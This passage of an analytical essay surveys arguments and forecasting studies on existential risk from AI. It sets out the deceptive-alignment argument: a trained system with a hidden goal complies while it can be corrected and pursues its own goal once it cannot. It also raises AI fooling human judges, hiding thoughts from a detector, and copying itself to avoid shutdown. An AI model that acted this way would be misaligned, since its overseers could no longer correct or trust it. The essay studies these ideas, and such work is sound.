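1. Training gives a system a goal of its own, through the mesa-optimisation that Garfinkel's critics had raised.
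2. Suppose that the system cares about what happens after training, understands that it is in training, and expects developers to change its goal if it misbehaves. It then has a reason to do what they want for now.
3. When it expects that nobody can correct it any longer, that reason disappears, and it pursues its own goal.

Bostrom's treacherous turn already included the last two steps. The 2019 argument added an explanation of where the hostile goal comes from. Developers could reward exactly the right behaviour and still get a system with a goal they didn't intend, whereas the owner in the paperclip story would be safe after typing in a better goal.

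The argument therefore replaces the idea that designers make a small error when they write down a goal. It also depends less on value fragility, since the goal that training produces may be nothing like human values. It does not require a sudden jump in capability, though a jump would leave less time to detect the deception. But it does require strong goal-directedness, because a system whose only goal is to do well on its present task gains nothing by waiting. It also requires instrumental convergence, since otherwise the system might have a strange goal but no reason to take power. The argument would give a new reason to worry to someone who rejected the old one because of the paperclip story, but not to someone who doubted that AI would have long-term goals at all.

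In his list, Yudkowsky argued that developers can check only what a system does during training, and that nobody knew how to give it a particular goal or confirm that it had one. Rewards from human judges do not solve this, because a system can also earn a high reward by fooling or replacing the judges. And if developers train a system against a detector of hostile thoughts, they may partly teach it to have hostile thoughts that the detector misses.

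Good behaviour is hard to interpret when a system might be hiding its goal. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system is deceptive, and it then passes all its safety tests. If deceptive and honest systems always pass, your estimate should stay at 20%. If honest systems always pass but half of deceptive ones fail, it should drop to about 11%. Shah expected weaker systems to try deception and do it badly, so on his view a long run of clean tests should be somewhat reassuring. Yudkowsky expected many of the worst problems to appear only in systems that were already dangerous, so the same run would reassure him much less.

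Carlsmith was suspicious of people who would accept no reassurance from evidence. In 2018 he overheard a discussion of "optimization daemons", an earlier name for systems with goals of their own. A worried participant said roughly that experiments could make him more concerned but only theoretical arguments could comfort him. Carlsmith replied in his essay that if signs of deception should make you more worried, then looking hard for them and finding none should make you at least slightly less worried. He accepted that some dangers might give little warning. He wrote that on some days he could not see how AI would go well, and on others a story in which many AI systems hide their aims and then rise up together seemed "pretty specific".

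### Two replies to Yudkowsky

Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* the same month with a list of agreements and disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that people might not agree about the danger before it arrived. But he thought Yudkowsky was often more confident than his arguments justified.

His first disagreement was about the critical try. He accepted that people must get alignment right the first time a system is strong enough to take over, but he thought they could learn something useful from experiments and failures before then. Yudkowsky had also written that developers could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so the two disagreed about how much of it would still apply to a system that strong.

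Yudkowsky thought such experiments would help only if researchers could foresee the problems that would appear later, reproduce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still worked in stronger ones. He thought researchers were unlikely to manage all three. Christiano was more hopeful, partly because he expected AI systems to help with alignment research before they could overpower humanity. He also expected a gradual takeoff, which would allow more of these experiments.

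Garfinkel's reply, also from June 2022, was about how much weight people should give Yudkowsky's estimates. He thought Yudkowsky had a mixed record of dramatic predictions about technology. At about 20, for example, Yudkowsky had expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default. Garfinkel acknowledged how young Yudkowsky had been. A failed forecast from the 1990s counts against adopting someone's probability without assessing the argument behind it, though it does not refute an argument made in 2022.

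Some people deferred to Yudkowsky and MIRI. One reader of "Death with Dignity" wrote that he considered the same scenario most likely as they did, because their reasoning had always seemed so good. Even a little deference to a very pessimistic person can raise an estimate substantially. If a researcher at 10% averages her estimate with Yudkowsky's, giving his a weight of one quarter and taking it to be 99%, she ends up at about 32%. That is more than triple her original estimate, although she may still reject half of his premises.

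### Yudkowsky's objections to "p(doom)"

The 99% in that example is invented, because Yudkowsky avoids giving a figure. He dislikes the habit of trading estimates under the name "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. A forum post of August 2025, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, reproduces his five objections:

- The useful question is how likely doom is *if* people take some particular action.
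- People with the same number may have completely different beliefs about how AI will go.
- The numbers are very rough, and forcing an intuition into that form may damage one's thinking.
- Most people have never practised making calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.
- The number works socially like a star sign, as a badge of what kind of person someone is.

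The second objection is clearly right, since two of Carlsmith's reviewers arrived at 2% for opposite reasons. The first is a reason to ask better questions, and several commenters thought it could be answered by stating the conditions. One of them thought it was reasonable to ask for the probability of an AI takeover, and found it odd that someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's would object. Others shared Yudkowsky's discomfort, including Neel Nanda, who had given Carlsmith a figure of 9%. When an interviewer asked for his probability, Nanda declined to give one because he wasn't confident in it and thought the custom of asking for such numbers made them seem more important than they are.

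Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters found this unclear as well, because it does not specify whose policy it is or whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10%, to 1% or to zero.

Another commenter blamed "Death with Dignity" for the popularity of p(doom), because Yudkowsky had measured dignity in it by the log odds of survival. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about changes in those odds and never tried to give an absolute number. On a log-odds scale, improving the odds of survival from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 counts as much as improving them from 1:1 to 2:1, so one can recommend such improvements without estimating the current odds. But he had also joked that doubling the chance of survival would take it "from 0% to 0%", which made clear that he thought the chance was close to zero.

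Without dated figures, it is impossible to tell whether criticism of the classical argument affected him. If it had lowered his probability of catastrophe from 99% to 97%, the odds would have fallen by a factor of three, but he would have sounded just as hopeless. The same proportional change in odds would lower another researcher's probability from 10% to about 3.5%.

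## Tests of whether argument changes anyone's estimate

New arguments, new AI systems and colleagues' opinions can all affect a researcher's estimate over several years, and their effects are hard to separate afterwards. A cleaner method is to ask people for their estimates, have them argue with someone who disagrees, and ask again. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has done this twice for the risk from AI. Two charitable funders took a cruder approach by offering money for arguments that challenged their own views.

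### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. About 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams. Experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments with each other only after that. The organisers could not reward correct predictions of extinction after the event, so they rewarded persuasive arguments, accurate short-term forecasts and correct guesses about what other participants would say. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

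| Final median, by 2100 | Catastrophe caused by AI | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

Neither event is the same as an existential catastrophe. A permanent AI takeover that left people alive would count as neither. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count as a catastrophe even if the survivors recovered completely.

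After four months of discussion, the AI experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that neither side had materially changed the other's estimates. They suspected that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially when no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should predict little harm by 2030. These participants also overestimated how worried the others would be. Bensinger had made a similar mistake about researchers outside MIRI.

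The discussion also left little time for the premises safety researchers had been disputing. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalled that the organisers asked each person to focus on at least 15 of 59 questions. He would rather have discussed a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely at why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

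The wording of a question can change estimates much more than months of argument. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found a median estimate of 5% for human extinction when it asked for a percentage. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about one in 15 million. Wording probably has less effect on experts who have already settled on a number, but nobody has shown how much less.

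Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before he saw the results and at 20% to 25% afterwards. He lowered his estimate in response to the forecasters' numbers because he respected their records. McCluskey's account of their arguments made him less inclined to defer to them, because he found the arguments poor, and he might have lowered his estimate further without it.

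### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group was eleven AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study.

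The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read introductory essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

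| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The study counted only extinction, or a collapse that left the world's population or economy tiny for a million years. It excluded a future in which people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control to AI.

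Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, by a total of about 51 percentage points, and none raised theirs. One person accounted for 30 of those points by going from 60% to 30%, and attributed the change partly to growing public attention to the risk. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and politicians were starting to respond to it. Three of the six, including this person, gave such responses as their reason.

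Only one of the other three described anything like being persuaded by an argument. This participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had reattributed some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people would survive. That lowered the estimate because the study's definition excluded such a takeover, though the participant may have been just as worried as before. The third gave no explanation.

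Five of the sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The study had no comparison group of similar people who stayed out of the discussions, so something else may have caused even these small changes.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's main arguments well. The sceptics emphasised that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and that killing everyone is hard. One concerned participant answered that survival also requires many things to go right. Soares had made the same point to Carlsmith. Rosenberg and colleagues allowed that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

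The two groups disagreed more about timing than about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%.

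### What they expected to change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 questions whose answers might change someone's estimate, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. For the most promising questions, each participant gave the probability of a "yes" and the risk they would then assign to AI. The organisers used those answers to calculate each participant's estimate after a "no". For example, a participant who puts the risk at 20% might give a "yes" a 35% chance and say she would then raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate after a "no" must be about 15.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%.

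The table shows the median answers to six of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does, or does not | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does, or does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25%, or 23% | 1% | 1%, or 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate has halved | 20% | 6%, or 32% | 3% | 0.10%, or 0.10% |
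| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28%, or 17% | 5% | 1%, or 0.02% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40%, or 19% | 2% | 0.20%, or 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2%, or 24% | 5% | 0.10%, or 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25%, or 25% | 10% | 0.10%, or 0.10% |

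The first question, about what METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find, was among the best at narrowing the gap between the two groups' estimates. For a typical pair, one from each group, learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but the sceptics thought a "yes" very unlikely, so they did not expect the question to change their minds much.

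Evidence might still resolve some of the other 95% of the disagreement, because the organisers never asked how people would react if several surprising things happened together. They may also have missed better questions, although they had considered suggestions from a related project. That project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), produced 75 questions about AI risk by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

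Each group expected to learn more from whether people like themselves changed their minds than from any other question due to be settled by 2030. For the concerned group, these people were Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah. If three of the five said their probability of existential catastrophe had halved, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%. The same news would not change the median sceptic's estimate.

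Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably not simple conformity. If researchers you trust become much less worried, they have probably learned something important. But when researchers rely on one another this way, their field can be slow to respond to criticism, because each may be waiting for the others to change their estimates first. Estimates from the five are also hard to track, since Nanda has declined to give a figure and Shah has admitted to being anchored on his old ones.

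### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own probabilities and offered $500,000 for analysis that moved any of them far enough. It put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, assuming someone developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. An entry could win by moving this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%. The fund also gave a 20% chance of AGI arriving by 2043, which an entry had to move down to 10% or up to 45%, and a 60% chance of it arriving by 2100, which an entry had to move down to 30%.

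This was an unusually direct test, since the fund stated its starting figures and how large a change would count. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists Grace's 2022 counterarguments among its tagged posts. But FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the fund closed less than two months after announcing the contest, so the closure is not evidence of whether the entries were persuasive.

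Jason Schukraft of Open Philanthropy announced a replacement that same month. Open Philanthropy (2023) called it the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's competition, but the prizes totaled only $225,000. An essay could win by changing the judges' central estimate or just the shape of their uncertainty, without moving a probability past a set threshold. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions and announced six winners, including Bates, who had argued in an essay that the usual way of multiplying premises overstates the risk. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for its write-up of the tournament.

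The winning essays were on the whole more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was. In the comments on the foundation's announcement of the winners, Schukraft warned against taking this as a sign that it was becoming less worried. He explained that the judges had chosen sceptical essays because they were looking for the best challenges to their own views. He did not think that the entries had collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He gave no figures, so a judge could have gone from 15% to 12%, or not moved at all. The contest does show that people can reward a criticism as excellent and still keep roughly the same estimate.

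### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
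| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less surprised by each of the four results, so someone unsure which group to trust about the *speed* of AI progress should now give the experts more weight. However, the same general improvement in language models probably caused all four results, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

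Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought an existential disaster was, so neither the optimists nor the pessimists can claim that better short-term forecasters agree with them.

The institute compared accuracy with the risk estimates that participants gave in 2022, so this cannot show whether the surprises later changed anyone's mind. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, which gives some evidence of how much the surprises could have changed their estimates. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1% under that assumption, compared with the original 0.38%. A superforecaster who became certain that such AI was coming might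 therefore still give an estimate well below the AI experts' 3%.

The institute had also contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten reported that most of them did not want to change their forecasts. The institute contacted them only about seven months after the tournament ended, and before most of the results in the table.

### Brief debates and slow reflection

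Participants in these studies discussed the risk with opponents who held very different views, whereas safety researchers mostly talk to colleagues they already respect. The concerned group said it would respond strongly if leading alignment researchers became less worried, so criticism from Christiano or Shah could have had more effect within the field than any superforecaster had in a video call. The 2023 study may therefore understate how much researchers can persuade one another.

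The study also came too late to measure how the criticism first affected researchers' estimates. By 2023 the main objections to the classical argument had been in print for years. If a safety researcher had gone from 50% to 25% after reading them in 2019, the study would have recorded only the 25%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters with no known history of believing the classical argument, so their estimates cannot show how someone's estimate changes when they stop believing it.

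Another objection is that a debate of a few weeks measures how people respond under pressure rather than what they believe after longer reflection. Several tournament participants blamed tiredness, slow exchanges in comment threads, and loyalty to their team. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Someone who has just defended an estimate against opponents may also be reluctant to abandon it, but might do so privately a year later.

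The adversarial collaboration partly answers this objection. It paid people for their time, added regular video calls to the written debate, and concentrated on one disagreement, yet the groups remained far apart. McCluskey also felt that the tournament's discussions stopped being very productive after a couple of weeks, so longer debates of the same kind would probably have achieved little more. But the collaboration lasted only eight weeks, so it doesn't show whether better discussions would change estimates over a longer period.

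A slow change in someone's estimate would be hard to detect over two months. If reflection lowered the estimate by 2% of its current value each month, 25% would become 24% in that time, a difference too small to distinguish from an ordinary change of mood. After four years, the estimate would be about 9.5%.

A debate might not produce a revision like Carlsmith's. He had already discussed his argument with reviewers who thought his 5% much too low, but he later attributed the revision partly to rethinking his own figures. To detect such revisions, the institute would have to ask the same people the same question several years apart and compare those who had studied the criticisms with those who had not.
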